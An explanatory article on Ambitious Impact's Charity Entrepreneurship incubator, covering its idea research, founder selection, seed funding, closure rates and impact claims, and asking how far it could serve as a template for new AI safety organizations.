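# Charity Entrepreneurship and the Ambitious Impact incubation model as a template for new AI safety organizations

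## What Charity Entrepreneurship is and where it came from

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) is a programme that creates new charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare. Ambitious Impact (AIM), a London nonprofit, has run it since 2018, and more than 50 charities have come out of it. Its unusual feature is the order of work. A charity normally begins with a founder who cares about some problem and goes looking for a way to help. AIM's researchers start by looking for an intervention, a specific way of helping, that seems to do a great deal of good for its cost. Only then does AIM recruit people to found a charity around it. Coefficient Giving, in *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), calls this founding nonprofits "in reverse". (Coefficient Giving is a large US funder, and AIM is one of its grantees.)

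Joey Savoie, one of the two founders, argued for this order when he announced the programme in *Introducing Charity Entrepreneurship*. He thought that most founders jump on the first opportunity they see, and that one person comparing options alone cannot match several person-years of work by specialists. In the discussion under the announcement, he gave rough guesses based on experience with only two charities. He expected about half the charities built on a researched idea to win a leading evaluator's support, compared with between one in ten and one in twenty of those whose idea came from elsewhere.

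This order also has a drawback, which AIM now acknowledges. In August 2026 AIM announced a round for animal charities, to begin in February 2027, and wrote that its ready-made ideas had attracted applicants who like being given an idea. It suspected that many strong founders had never applied because finding the solution is the part they enjoy. Most of the recommendations in that round will therefore be "frontier problems", which come without a specified solution, and founders will have three funded months to explore them. Founders already had some latitude before this change. Samantha Kagel, AIM's chief executive, told Coefficient Giving that roughly a quarter of the new organizations depart from AIM's initial guidance by the end of the programme.

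CE is an incubator, which means it helps create new organizations. An accelerator tries to speed up young organizations that already have founders and a project. A grantmaker chooses among proposals, funds the ones it likes and mostly leaves others to build the organizations. These categories overlap. AIM also makes grants, and Savoie himself compared CE to Y Combinator, the Californian start-up programme that most people would call an accelerator. Even among incubators, most expect founders to arrive with their own idea.

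### From Charity Science to Ambitious Impact

CE grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *How Did It All Start?* (2021), Savoie and Kat Woods first set up Charity Science, which raised almost $400,000 for charities that evaluators already rated highly. The team then came to think that starting one new charity of that quality might do more good than further fundraising. In 2016, four of them spent six months looking for a charity to start.

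They worked mainly from a list of charities that GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, wished existed, and chose to send text messages reminding parents in India to have their children vaccinated. Davis (2016), in *Charity Science*, announced the launch of Charity Science Health that August. He cited four randomized trials and two related reviews, which found that vaccination rates rose by 8.7 to 17.6 percentage points. Two pilot trials had found no significant effect, but he gave them little weight because they were small. In November the new charity received $200,000 for its first year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Charity Science* (2017), the money was part of a series of grants that GiveWell used to create future top charities.

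The second charity was closer to CE's later model. Brendan Eappen had read the team's published research and wanted to work on another idea on the list, adding iron to flour to reduce anaemia. He had hoped to do it as a department of Charity Science, but Savoie encouraged him to found his own organization, and the team gave him $30,000 and an hour of mentoring a week. Eappen found a co-founder, and the two set up Fortify Health, which also won GiveWell's backing. Savoie concluded that a modest amount of money and advice, combined with a well-chosen idea, could produce a good charity.

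He and Karolina Sarek, a researcher who had studied the cost-effectiveness of charitable work, founded CE as a separate organization in 2018 and ran its first formal programme in 2019. In May of that year, GiveWell (2019) decided to stop supporting Charity Science Health, one of the two precedents, and dropped its plan to assess it as a possible top charity. GiveWell then recommended a final grant of $214,425 to fund the charity until May 2020 while it looked for other money. In 2020 the charity merged with Suvita, a graduate of CE's first programme that worked on much the same problem.

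CE began as a project of a Canadian charity and became a registered charity in England and Wales in late 2021. On 8 February 2024, *Ambitious Impact (AIM)* (Savoie and Sarek, 2024) announced that the organization was taking that name and keeping "Charity Entrepreneurship" for its incubation programme. By then the organization had founded 31 projects and had also begun to train grantmakers and researchers. According to the announcement, the founders saw more promise in such training programmes than in pushing CE to 20 charities a year, because they expected conditions in the wider philanthropic sector to limit how many new charities could start.

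AIM changed its mind fairly quickly. For 2025 and 2026, it planned to trim its newer programmes and launch about 20 charities a year after all. By then it had secured more money for charities in their second and third years, and it now named a shortage of strong founders as its constraint.

Both founders stepped back over the same period. Sarek left the staff in 2024, and Savoie announced in February 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year. The board chose Kagel from over 100 candidates to succeed him. She had run AIM's programmes for a year and a half and became chief executive on 1 December 2025. Charity Entrepreneurship's *About CE* lists Savoie, Sarek and co-founders of two charities that went through the programme among the current trustees. A board with these members knows the work very well but provides little outside oversight.

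AIM, whose legal name is still Charity Entrepreneurship, is a small organization. Its audited accounts for the year to 31 March 2025 show income of £4.3 million, down from £5.0 million the year before, and spending of £4.0 million. About half of the spending, £1.97 million, was grants to other organizations, much of it start-up money for new charities. AIM had 11 employees on average, none of whom earned more than £60,000, and its research team shrank during the year to three full-time employees. It launched nine charities that year and spent at most about £220,000 on each, on average, in addition to grants. The actual average was lower because the £2.0 million not spent on grants also paid for AIM's other programmes, including one for companies whose founders commit part of their profits to charity.

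### The terms in which CE reckons

AIM chooses its ideas largely by cost-effectiveness, the good done per unit of money spent. Researchers in global health often compare a programme's cost-effectiveness with that of giving the money directly to poor households. Cash is a natural benchmark because it is easy to deliver at scale and lets recipients decide what they need, so a more elaborate programme should at least beat it. For example, AIM estimates that ACTRA, a charity it launched in 2024 to reduce crime in Latin America through cognitive behavioural therapy, is 13 to 29 times as cost-effective as cash. That range is wide, and the charity is very young.

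Health programmes more often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The count has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its severity)

Severity runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Someone who dies 30 years early loses 30 DALYs, and someone who lives ten years with a condition of severity 0.2 loses two. AIM estimates that Respira Health, which offers digital rehabilitation to people with chronic lung disease in India, can avert a DALY for $20. $1 million would avert 50,000 if the cost held at that scale. For animals, AIM uses a parallel unit, the suffering-adjusted day, and credits the water-quality work of Scale Welfare, a fish charity, with averting 44.6 of these per dollar. Deciding how many days of a fish's suffering equal a year of a person's life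 takes a moral judgement, and people who accept the same data can still disagree about it.

A charity may also do work that would have happened anyway. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization, and Kagel says that AIM estimates this for each of its charities. The estimate has to cover inputs as well as results, because the donors might have given to something else good and the founders might have done other useful work. Savoie applied this reasoning to his own career in the founding announcement. He estimated that starting a charity and getting it to run without its founders takes three to eight years. An incubator might launch two or three charities in each of those years, so he would be giving up one charity of his own for 6 to 24 founded by others, and he did not believe he was 6 to 24 times as good a founder as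 they were. This argument holds only if most of those charities would not have existed otherwise. As evidence, Savoie cited Fortify Health's founders, who thought they would not have started without his mentoring and the initial funding. Their testimony is some support, though people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done.

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organization's work should produce its result. Charity Science Health's was roughly that hospitals and other partners would sign parents up, the parents would get a message when a vaccination was due, more of them would bring the child in, and fewer children would die of diseases that vaccines prevent. Writing out the steps shows which ones have evidence behind them. The trials that Davis cited addressed whether the messages would increase vaccination, but they could not show how cheaply the team could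 sign parents up.

Several outside organizations do this kind of assessment professionally, and their verdicts matter a lot to a young charity because donors follow them. GiveWell studies programmes in global health and poverty, recommends a very short list of top charities, and directs grants to others it finds promising. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to commit part of what they make from selling their companies to charity, and its researchers advise them on where to give it. Animal Charity Evaluators reviews animal charities and funds the ones it recommends. Its *Recommended Charity Fund* (2026) reports that it paid them nearly $1.9 million in February 2026.

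Charity Entrepreneurship's *Join Our Incubation Program* names GiveWell, Founders Pledge and Rethink Priorities as professional evaluators that have recognized its charities. Rethink Priorities has closer ties to CE than the other two because its founders, Marcus Davis and Peter Hurford, were members of the original Charity Science team.

### Why people in AI safety look to CE

A technical AI safety organization does research or builds tools to make AI systems safer. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving their users. An AI governance nonprofit works on laws, standards and institutions, mainly by doing policy research, explaining technical matters to officials, and lobbying. People in both fields look to CE because many of them see far more people who want to do this work than organizations to employ them. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started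 Apollo, guessed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that able candidates outnumbered places by between 2 and 20 to one. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year and the number of working researchers 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applications per working researcher doubles about every two years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but that 2,000 to 2,500 people will still finish one in 2026.

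Having many applicants does not prove that there are too few organizations. Hobbhahn admitted that he had no solid method behind his range, and both he and Kidd pointed out that they were biased as founders. The 2026 review found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders. When MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they mainly described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise beginners, and a new organization has to find its supervisors in that same small pool. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that new organizations would give them the chance. He may be right, but training supervisors this way takes time. CE, in any case, left AI safety to others. Savoie's founding announcement had listed the "far future", which in effective altruism covers long-term risks such as those from AI, as a possible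 subject for the programme's second year. But when a forum user asked in October 2023 *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI*, Savoie replied that funders had offered CE money for this many times, that it did not expect to work on AI however much money was available, and that none of its staff ranked AI as their top cause. Catalyze Impact, a new organization, planned to start an incubator like CE's for AI safety research organizations in 2024.

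## How the programme turns an idea into a funded charity

In CE's standard programme, AIM researches ideas, selects founders, trains them while they look for a co-founder, shares their proposals with donors, and then supports the charities that get funded. An organization using CE as a template could copy only some of these steps.

Kangaroo care is a useful example because it has gone through the steps twice. It is a treatment for babies who weigh less than 2.5 kg at birth. A parent holds the baby against bare skin for long periods, the mother feeds it only breast milk, and nurses watch it closely. AIM recommended the idea in 2023 and again after a review of its past recommendations in late 2024. These recommendations led to two charities, Ansh in India and First Embrace in Nigeria.

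### Cutting a long list to a few ideas

Each research round covers one subject, such as farmed animals, and begins with a long list of possible interventions. In two rounds that finished around July 2024, Charity Entrepreneurship cut about 240 global health ideas to four and about 130 animal ideas to three. Researchers spend minutes on each idea at the start and weeks on each at the end. The main stages below come from Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022*. AIM has since changed its methods to work faster, so the hours are only a guide.

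| Stage | What the researchers do | Ideas left | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Ask experts and organizations, read widely, drop obviously weak ideas | 200–350 | 50 |
| Quick rating | Two researchers rate each idea independently, taking 2–12 minutes each | about 60 | 190 |
| Sorting | Spend half an hour each on the evidence, the difficulty of execution and a rough cost-effectiveness model | about 15 | 130 |
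| Shallow investigation | Spend 5–10 hours on each idea, interview experts, look for evidence against it | 5–10 | 150 |
| Deep dive | Write a full report on each idea | 2–4 | 700–900 |

The quick rating eliminates about three-quarters of the ideas. This lets a small team consider hundreds, but it must also eliminate some good ones, and AIM has few ways of finding out which. Charity Entrepreneurship warned that leaving an idea off one list of more than 300 did not mean it judged the idea to lack merit.

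In the deep dive, the researchers write out the theory of change and grade the evidence for each step. They also compare countries, interview experts, and ask whether there is room for a new charity and what could stop it from working. They treat their cost-effectiveness model as only one input, because such models are prone to error. They also use a weighted factor model, in which they score an idea on several criteria and give each one a weight. This lets them include things that are hard to measure, such as a government's willingness to cooperate, though the weights are a matter of judgement.

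AIM compares the resulting estimates with a cost-effectiveness threshold, which it has adjusted as circumstances changed. For health policy ideas in 2021–22, the threshold was five times the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. In the next global health round, which ran from late 2022 to early 2023, AIM thought GiveWell had plenty of money to give and wanted charities that could use it. So AIM looked for ideas that could absorb at least $5 million within five years, and required only that they match GiveWell's top charities, at about ten times the value of cash or $100 per DALY averted. Seeking scale involves a trade-off, since charities tend to become less cost-effective as they grow.

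Kangaroo care came out of that round at about $97 per DALY. That was so close to the cutoff that a small change in almost any assumption would have put it above it, so the estimate alone cannot have settled the matter. Charity Entrepreneurship (2023) gave other reasons for the recommendation. The treatment could prevent close to a third of deaths among the babies who need it, the World Health Organization supported it, and few babies were getting it. But a charity would depend on very good relations with hospitals and officials, which made the idea riskier than most in global health.

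Some estimates depend heavily on which costs the researchers count. One idea in the same batch was to lobby governments to pay for new antibiotics in a way that rewards companies for developing them. AIM estimated the cost at $0.10 per DALY if it counted only the charity's spending. Including the governments' spending raised the estimate to $110, which was too high to clear the bar.

AIM also applies the bar when there are no trials to draw on. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Establishing a Livelihoods Evaluator* recommends a charity that would tell donors which programmes do most to raise poor people's incomes. The evidence was mainly theoretical argument and the record of existing evaluators, and the 11 experts who answered a survey only marginally preferred this option to two others. AIM assumed a 56% chance of success, discounted by 70% the sums that earlier evaluators had moved, and still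 got a result well above its target. Discounting like this is sensible, but the inputs are still weak, and any estimate of an AI policy institute's value would rely on inputs at least as weak.

For animal charities, AIM has become less willing to produce a single number. *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* (Fairless, Murar and Cox, 2026) announced new guidance on the suffering-adjusted day. Since April 2026, AIM has preferred to report the time animals spend in each intensity of pain separately, because it is very unsure how to weigh the intensities against each other.

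Ambitious Impact (AIM) researches ideas so that founders don't have to find their own, but founders still have to want to work on one of them. AIM says that some recommended ideas go unused in every round, and it offers several of them again later. Hypertension, for instance, mostly affects older people in middle-income countries and rarely interests participants. Other ideas go unused because two people who want to work together find that a different idea suits them both.

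### Choosing the founders

AIM receives thousands of applications for each programme's 10 to 20 places. In a public Q&A, Charity Entrepreneurship (2022) estimated that it had received about 3,000 applications, but that only two or three hundred came from relevant candidates. It accepted about 20 people, or roughly one in every 10 to 15 relevant candidates.

The selection has five stages, which take an applicant about eight hours in all:

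1. A written form with a CV and two short questions (30 minutes).
2. A test task in which applicants compare their own best career options, using a method that CE supplies (three hours).
3. A recorded interview with general and situational questions (30 minutes).
4. A second test task on factors that CE has found to matter in founding a charity (three hours).
5. A live interview about the applicant's behaviour, handling of evidence and ideas about impact (one hour).

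The career task shows how people weigh priorities and trade-offs when the question matters to them, and rejected applicants get some career planning out of it. Charity Entrepreneurship blinds the process where it can, to reduce bias. It describes the process as highly predictive of founding potential but gives no figures. AIM can see how the people it accepts turn out, but most of those it rejects will never start a charity, so it cannot easily learn how many good founders it has missed.

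AIM looks for character more than credentials. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that the common traits are grit, "irrepressibility" and a dogged focus on impact, and that one co-founder can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Answering questions for Ambitious Impact in September 2025, Savoie said he had once overvalued expertise in a charity's subject and undervalued hard work. He said academics had "categorically struggled" in the programme while entrepreneurs had done very well, and that he would definitely take an entrepreneur without research skills over a researcher without entrepreneurial ones.

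He could do so because AIM's research team has already done most of the research. The preference for generalists follows from this first step of the programme, and an incubator that expected founders to work out their own solutions would have less reason to prefer them. CE itself makes exceptions, as in 2023, when it recommended a charity to discourage biological research that could cause a pandemic and warned that success would depend on finding founders with years of relevant experience and credibility among academics. For kangaroo care, it thought a generalist could do the job and listed a healthcare background as nice to have.

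Savoie also said that, of all the factors AIM can track, the choice of co-founders is "easily the most predictive" of how a charity turns out, well ahead of the idea. AIM's research into ideas may still add a lot, because Savoie was comparing only ideas that had passed a severe filter. Differences among the last four ideas on a list barely show how much better those four are than the 236 that AIM discarded. But the founders had also passed a severe filter, and differences among them still mattered a great deal, so an incubator with a fixed budget might reasonably spend more of it on finding people.

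### Eight weeks of working in pairs

Preparation begins about six weeks before the programme, with a weekly book club and optional modules on subjects such as reading scientific studies. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, participants in the full-time programme first spend five weeks, three online and two in London, finding a co-founder and an idea. They then spend three weeks writing a proposal with their co-founder. AIM covers the cost.

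The programme matches co-founders through short projects. Participants work in changing pairs on pieces of a possible charity, such as a review of the evidence, a budget or a plan for the first year. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program* reports 42 such projects. Each week, participants say which ideas and people they prefer, and staff use the answers to choose the next pairs. At the end of this phase, staff recommend teams based on these preferences and on what they think each team could achieve.

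Through the projects, participants learn skills they will need and find out what it is like to work with each other under pressure. Much of what they draft goes into the final proposal. Staff also see how people work, which a few hours of selection cannot show them. Charity Entrepreneurship reports that alumni name the matching as the most valuable part of the programme. But the choice is narrow, because a cohort usually has 10 to 15 people. A participant in a group of 12 has 11 possible partners and perhaps five or six ideas to agree on.

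Kagel says a common reason teams fail to carry out a good idea is that the co-founders split up or work together badly. AIM now tries to get participants to have more conflict early in the programme, so that they can see how constructively they resolve it, or part quickly if they can't. Splitting up in the third week does little harm, but founders who split up a year later may already have staff, a grant and a government partner.

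The staff gradually give up control. The programme starts out quite structured, but by the end participants have a large goal and two weeks to meet it. Some of them change the idea. AIM's 2023 recommendation named nine countries where a kangaroo care charity might work, among them Pakistan, Mali and Sierra Leone. It mentioned India only as the place where another organization, r.i.c.e., was already piloting the approach. Ansh nevertheless chose to work in Rajasthan, India. It also launched earlier than planned. AIM had advertised the idea for its July–August programme, but Charity Entrepreneurship lists Ansh among the four charities from the February–March one.

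### The first grant

In the last weeks, each team writes a proposal with a plan and a budget. AIM's staff comment on it and then send it to the seed network, a group of about 30 individual donors. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, members must be able to give more than $10,000 a year to new charities and to decide within about nine days. Members get the research reports and the proposals, attend a short meeting, and choose which charities to fund, if any.

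Grants have grown over the years. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), CE's best-known charity, needed $60,000 to launch in 2020. In 2022, CE was offering $25,000 to $100,000 per team, and the ceiling has since risen to $200,000. The four charities from the autumn of 2024 raised $647,000, an average of about $162,000 each. Five more raised just over $650,000 in the spring of 2025, or about $130,000 each, and another four raised $696,000 that December, or $174,000 each.

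Roughly 85% of participants get funding for their first year, so the donors do little of the screening. Ambitious Impact's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities* says that most members spend 2 to 10 hours on a round of four to eight charities, or between 15 minutes and two and a half hours on each. Donors mostly trust AIM's research and its choice of people.

The network mainly speeds up funding. Donors commit within a week of the end of the programme, so founders can start work instead of spending months asking for money. This quick funding depends on AIM's reputation as well as on the proposals. Savoie said that a number of funders he knows are more excited about an AIM charity than about an identical one that has not been through the programme, and he thought the same was true of good job candidates. A new incubator could copy the proposal template and the nine-day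 deadline immediately, but it would have to earn this trust. If it worked on AI, it would also need different donors, because CE's network is made up of people recruited for their interest in CE's own causes.

### Support, and the expectation that weak charities close

A charity that is a few weeks old usually has no legal registration. AIM therefore uses fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives donations for a new one and lets it operate under the sponsor's legal and tax status. Founders with a grant can then start work without waiting for registration, which can take months. AIM's main partner is Players Philanthropy Fund in Maryland, which opens a separate bank account for each project and lets US donors make tax-deductible gifts. In the year to March 2025, AIM added a second sponsor, Anti Entropy, for charities that want more hands-on help.

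AIM also offers advisers, retreats, help with hiring and visas, desks in its London office, and mentoring, which it described in 2022 as weekly and ongoing. Charities could put a small share of their donations into a common "rainy day fund" for any member whose next grant came late. Founders set their own salaries and run independent organizations. AIM values this independence because it believes that people work far harder and better on a project they own than they would as programme directors in a larger charity, and that small organizations move faster.

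Participants learn how to measure outcomes during the programme, and AIM helps them set benchmarks while they pilot. It encourages them to write down in advance which results would lead them to expand and which would lead them to close. Each charity reports its results to AIM once a year, and in 2022 AIM offered to pay for outside evaluations. Kagel thinks "the real failures are when orgs have middling impact for too long," and AIM wants charities that miss their benchmarks to shut down so that the money and people can go elsewhere.

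The model relies heavily on this expectation. AIM can launch charities on a margin as small as kangaroo care's because a pilot should soon show whether the estimate was right, and about a quarter of its charities close within two years. Closing is easier when the evidence is clear, as it is for a charity that treats babies and can count how many survive. A charity that lobbies a ministry may wait years to learn anything, and its founders can always believe that success is close.

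### The gap after the first year

The seed grant lasts about a year, and large funders usually want a longer record before they commit. AIM calls the period in between a "valley of death". A charity in its second or third year may have a promising pilot but still need money to improve the programme, measure its results properly or enter another country. AIM says such a charity typically needs $50,000 to $300,000. Without this funding, even a good charity can close, so the closure doesn't show whether the idea worked.

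One of AIM's two main remedies is the funding circle, a group of donors who look for and discuss grants in one field together. AIM ran four of these in the year to March 2025, for global health, animal welfare, mental health and "meta" charities, which help other charities or donors do more good. Together they granted $5.8 million, including $1.8 million from the mental health circle and $650,000 from the animal welfare circle. These sums are large compared with the seed grants, but some of the money went to charities AIM had not incubated.

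The other remedy is a partnership AIM secured in March 2025, which provides $500,000 a year for three years to CE charities between 12 and 36 months old. Good Ventures, a US foundation, lists a grant of $750,000 over three years to AIM's Amplification Fund, which appears to be the same fund. The grant is only for global health and development charities, and if the funds are the same, it supplies half of the money.

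The partnership will help, but it is too small to close the funding gap. At that year's rate of nine launches, up to 18 charities would be in their second or third year at any one time, and splitting the fund equally would give each less than $28,000. The fund will have to choose a few, and be more selective if AIM reaches 20 launches a year. Ansh closed its gap with a different source of funding, a grant of nearly $2 million from GiveWell.

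### Kangaroo care goes round again

AIM had recommended setting up kangaroo care wards inside hospitals, but Ansh changed the plan as it grew. Kagel says training and equipment turned out to be more cost-effective than setting up entire wards, and that by mid-2026 Ansh was treating over 1,600 babies a month. Ansh's pilot, which reached about 2,400 babies, also gave AIM data that it had lacked in 2023 from a charity of the kind it was proposing.

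AIM used these data when it reconsidered the idea. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Kangaroo Care for Low-Birth-Weight Babies* estimates that the treatment cuts newborn deaths by 25%, a more cautious figure than the 33% on AIM's page for donors. It models a charity in Pakistan that copies Ansh's lighter approach, works in 15 hospitals and reaches 18,000 babies a year, at $50 per DALY. In 2023 AIM had been content with a generalist founder, but it now thought that founders would benefit from a medical background and that a local founder would find it easier to win over hospitals.

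The founders again chose a different location. Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) introduced First Embrace, which Wesley Quadros and Ikra Gulzar founded to work in Kano State in northern Nigeria. They planned to set up dedicated wards and treat 600 babies in a first-year pilot. They projected that the pilot would save 156 lives at $1,536 each, or $23 per DALY, which is less than a quarter of the cost per DALY that AIM originally estimated for the idea.

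Those numbers are hard to reconcile. The founders thought up to 30% of low-birth-weight babies in Nigeria might die. If 180 of the 600 babies would otherwise have died and kangaroo care prevented a third of those deaths, the pilot would save about 60 lives, at roughly $4,000 each for the same total cost. The projection may cover more babies than the pilot does, and a donor reviewing the proposal would have done well to ask whether it does.

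## What the incubator's own figures show

The founders of First Embrace made that projection themselves, and most of what AIM publishes about its charities likewise starts from the charities' own yearly reports. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Summary of our charities' impact* explains that staff also consider the conclusions of funders and independent researchers, give some sources more weight than others, and generally take a conservative view. It does not include the weights or a result for every charity, so outsiders have to work from totals and a few examples.

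### The 40/40/20 estimate

By March 2023, CE had launched 23 charities. Writing for CE that month, Zarosa (2023) estimated in *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* that 40% of them matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields, such as those that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommends. Another 40% were in a "steady state", meaning they were doing some good but had not reached that level, or their cost-effectiveness was less clear. The other 20% had closed or might close.

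That is roughly nine, nine and five charities. Zarosa did not list which charities were in each group. Every new charity went into the middle group for its first year, so that group included the five from the 2022 programme. About nine of the 18 older charities were supposedly among the best in their fields. A 50% success rate by that standard would be extraordinary, since most of the 18 were less than four years old.

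By the time it had 27 charities, CE had softened its claim to a forecast. It wrote that about 80% of its charities survived and that about half of the survivors were "on track to being global field leaders", which is still about 40% of the total.

The same summary contains an estimate that cannot be right as written. CE thought its average co-founder did as much good as someone who gives about $380,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, and that the best third of founders did four times as much. If the best third average $1.52 million, the average for all founders is $507,000 even if everyone else achieves nothing. For the overall average to be $380,000, each of the other founders would have to do about $190,000 worth of harm a year. By "average", CE may have meant a typical founder rather than the mean, but then the figure is of little use for judging the programme's total impact.

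### How many charities have closed

Kagel told Coefficient Giving in July 2026 that the two-year closure rate was about 25%. She thought it could be higher, because a portfolio built around a few very large successes should have many failures. On its page for donors, Ambitious Impact gives a two-year rate of around 20%. The 20% figure from 2023 measures something else, because it had no time limit and included charities that were still open.

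Savoie had been more cautious than Kagel about risk. In 2023, when a reader of Zarosa's post suggested riskier projects, Savoie replied that weaker charities might draw funders away from stronger ones.

Checking the closure rate requires knowing what happened to each cohort. The launches are fairly easy to count, but the closures are not.

| Cohort | Launched | Running total | Documented closures and mergers |
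|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17, before the programme | 2 | 2 | Charity Science Health merged with Suvita in 2020 |
| 2019 | 6 | 8 | – |
| 2020 | 5 | 13 | – |
| 2021 | 5 | 18 | Healthier Hens closed after three years |
| 2022 | 5 | 23 | Maternal Health Initiative and Center for Effective Aid Policy closed in 2024 |
| Early 2023 | 4 | 27 | – |
| Later 2023 | 4 | 31 | – |
| Early 2024 | 9 | 40 | – |
| Autumn 2024 | 4 | 44 | – |
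| Spring 2025 | 5 | 49 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 4 | 53 | – |

Most of the launch counts come from CE's announcements. The count of four for later 2023 is the 31 charities CE reported in February 2024 minus the 27 it had after its first round of 2023. The running total matches Zarosa's figure of 23 only if it includes the two charities from before the programme, one of which had already merged into another charity on the list.

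A cohort with a dash in the last column may still include closed charities, because Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* lists founders by year without marking whose charities have closed. It lists the founders of all three closed charities in the table the same way as the others. At Kagel's rate, about ten of the 40 charities launched by early 2024 would have closed within two years, but the table shows only two that did. Both were in the 2022 cohort of five, so that year's rate was at least 40%. The third, Healthier Hens, launched in October 2021, according to EA Forum's *Healthier Hens*, and stayed open too long to count in a two-year rate.

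It is also unclear which organizations AIM counts as its charities. The Happier Lives Institute is in the 2019 cohort although it existed before the programme. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting 2023 Incubated Charities Round 1* mentions two more organizations that started during that round but were "not officially incubated". A special programme in 2024 produced five organizations that raise money for effective charities, and CE's *Trustees' Annual Report* lists these separately. In August 2025, CE wrote that it had incubated over 50 charities. The table gives 49 at that point, so CE was probably counting some of these extra organizations.

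Coefficient Giving's interviewer went further and spoke of over 50 charities "that are still active". If a quarter of charities close, AIM would have had to launch about 67 for 50 to survive. AIM could settle this by publishing a list of every charity's launch date and current status. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the closure rate is rising or whether the charities that close are the weak ones.

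### People reached and people helped

AIM's best-known totals, which count the people and animals its charities have "reached", have changed a good deal from one publication to the next.

| Date | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Over 15 million | Potential to reach up to 2.5 billion a year |
| 2024 | Over 35 million | Potential to help over 2 billion |
| Year to March 2025 | Over 47 million | – |
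| August 2025 | Over 75 million, and also 35+ million | Potential to help over 1 billion, and also 1+ billion reached |
| July 2026 | 75 million | 1 billion reached |
| August 2026 | 35+ million | 10+ billion reached |

The rise in the number of people from 15 to 75 million could be growth. In August 2025, Charity Entrepreneurship gave both 75 million and 35 million in a single recruitment post. The lower figure matches the total on its 2024 page *Our Charities*, and CE seems to have left it in standard text that it reuses. The jump from 47 to 75 million is harder to explain because it took about five months, whereas the previous increase of 32 million took two years. AIM may have started to count something new.

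The animal totals cannot all use the same definition. The total fell from 2.5 billion to 1 billion as the wording changed from "potential" to "reached". Then Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare*, the page for the round that opened in August 2026, gave a figure ten times as high as the one Coefficient Giving had published a month earlier. Growth can't explain a tenfold rise in a month, so either the definition changed or someone made a mistake. In 2023, the total depended almost entirely on one charity, the Shrimp Welfare Project, which had signed 11 memoranda with producers and other partners that might improve the lives of more than 2.5 billion shrimp a year. Its work then in progress covered up to 125 million.

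The 2023 figure for people has a similar problem. Zarosa credited Family Empowerment Media, which broadcasts family planning messages on Nigerian radio, with 15 million listeners, roughly equal to CE's headline total. Later in the same post, Zarosa wrote that the charity had reached an estimated 5 million listeners in Kano State and had the partnerships and capacity to reach 10 million more in three other states. If that is right, the charity had not yet reached two-thirds of the 15 million.

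Even an accurate count of listeners doesn't show how many people the broadcasts helped. Zarosa reported that contraceptive use in Kano rose by 75%, or about 250,000 users, in the period that overlapped with the campaign, and that this may have prevented 200 maternal deaths. Those results are important if the broadcasts caused them, but the rise may have had other causes too. Suvita had sent vaccination reminders to 600,000 families, and 14,000 additional children had been vaccinated, or about one for every 43 families.

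Nick Laing, who works in Uganda, made this objection under Zarosa's post. He said that he could reach a million people there with any message for $10,000, and that only the result of the message matters. Zarosa largely agreed, but replied that many of the charities were too young for anyone to measure their impact objectively, and that many would need to run randomized trials. The charities' age is a good reason to have no impact total yet, but the number of people reached is not a substitute for one.

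Some of AIM's figures that seem to conflict are compatible. AIM says in one place that 85% of participants get seed funding, and in another that 95% of projects do. If one participant in ten leaves without founding anything, and donors fund 95% of the rest, about 85% of participants end up with funding. The share of participants who don't found a charity has sometimes been much larger. In *Presenting*, Savoie (writing as Joey, 2021) reported that 27 people graduated that year and five charities launched. Many of the graduates who didn't found one went to work elsewhere.

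The money that charities have raised is easier to check, because grants leave records. The total was over $22.5 million in March 2023 and over $68 million by August 2025. The money has been unevenly distributed. As of 2023, GiveWell had provided more than $10 million of the roughly $25 million raised, all of it to Fortify Health, which started before the programme existed.

### The "60 times" comparison

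CE has also described some of its charities as up to 60 times as cost-effective as giving cash. One version of this figure comes from the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), which persuades governments to regulate lead paint. CE took an analysis by GiveWell and converted it into a cost of about $836 for each DALY that cash transfers avert. LEEP's team put the cost of its own first pilot at $14 per DALY:

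$836 ÷ $14 ≈ 60

The division is correct, but the two numbers are of very different quality. GiveDirectly, which hands out the cash, is large and has been studied extensively. The $14 is a young charity's estimate of its own pilot, and CE warns in a footnote that the comparison is not like for like. The $836 also depends on a judgement about how much extra income is worth as much as a year of healthy life, because cash mostly raises people's incomes. The result is very sensitive to the smaller number. If LEEP's true cost were $42, the multiple would drop to 20.

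The other 60 is Rethink Priorities' estimate for Family Empowerment Media, which it reached after changing a model in three ways and assuming that the effect lasts two years. The charity's own team had estimated 22 times cash, and Founders Pledge 26. CE's figure for Fortify Health was 11. So 60 was the highest estimate for two charities out of 27, which is not enough to treat it as typical.

Charity Entrepreneurship's August 2025 recruitment post switched the benchmark from cash to "top GiveWell charities" and rated many of its own charities as up to 20 to 60 times as cost-effective. AIM puts those top charities at about ten times cash, so the post's figures imply that many CE charities are up to 200 to 600 times as cost-effective as cash, or avert a DALY for $1.40 to $4.20. AIM's current page for donors puts its strongest performers at 20 to 30 times cash.

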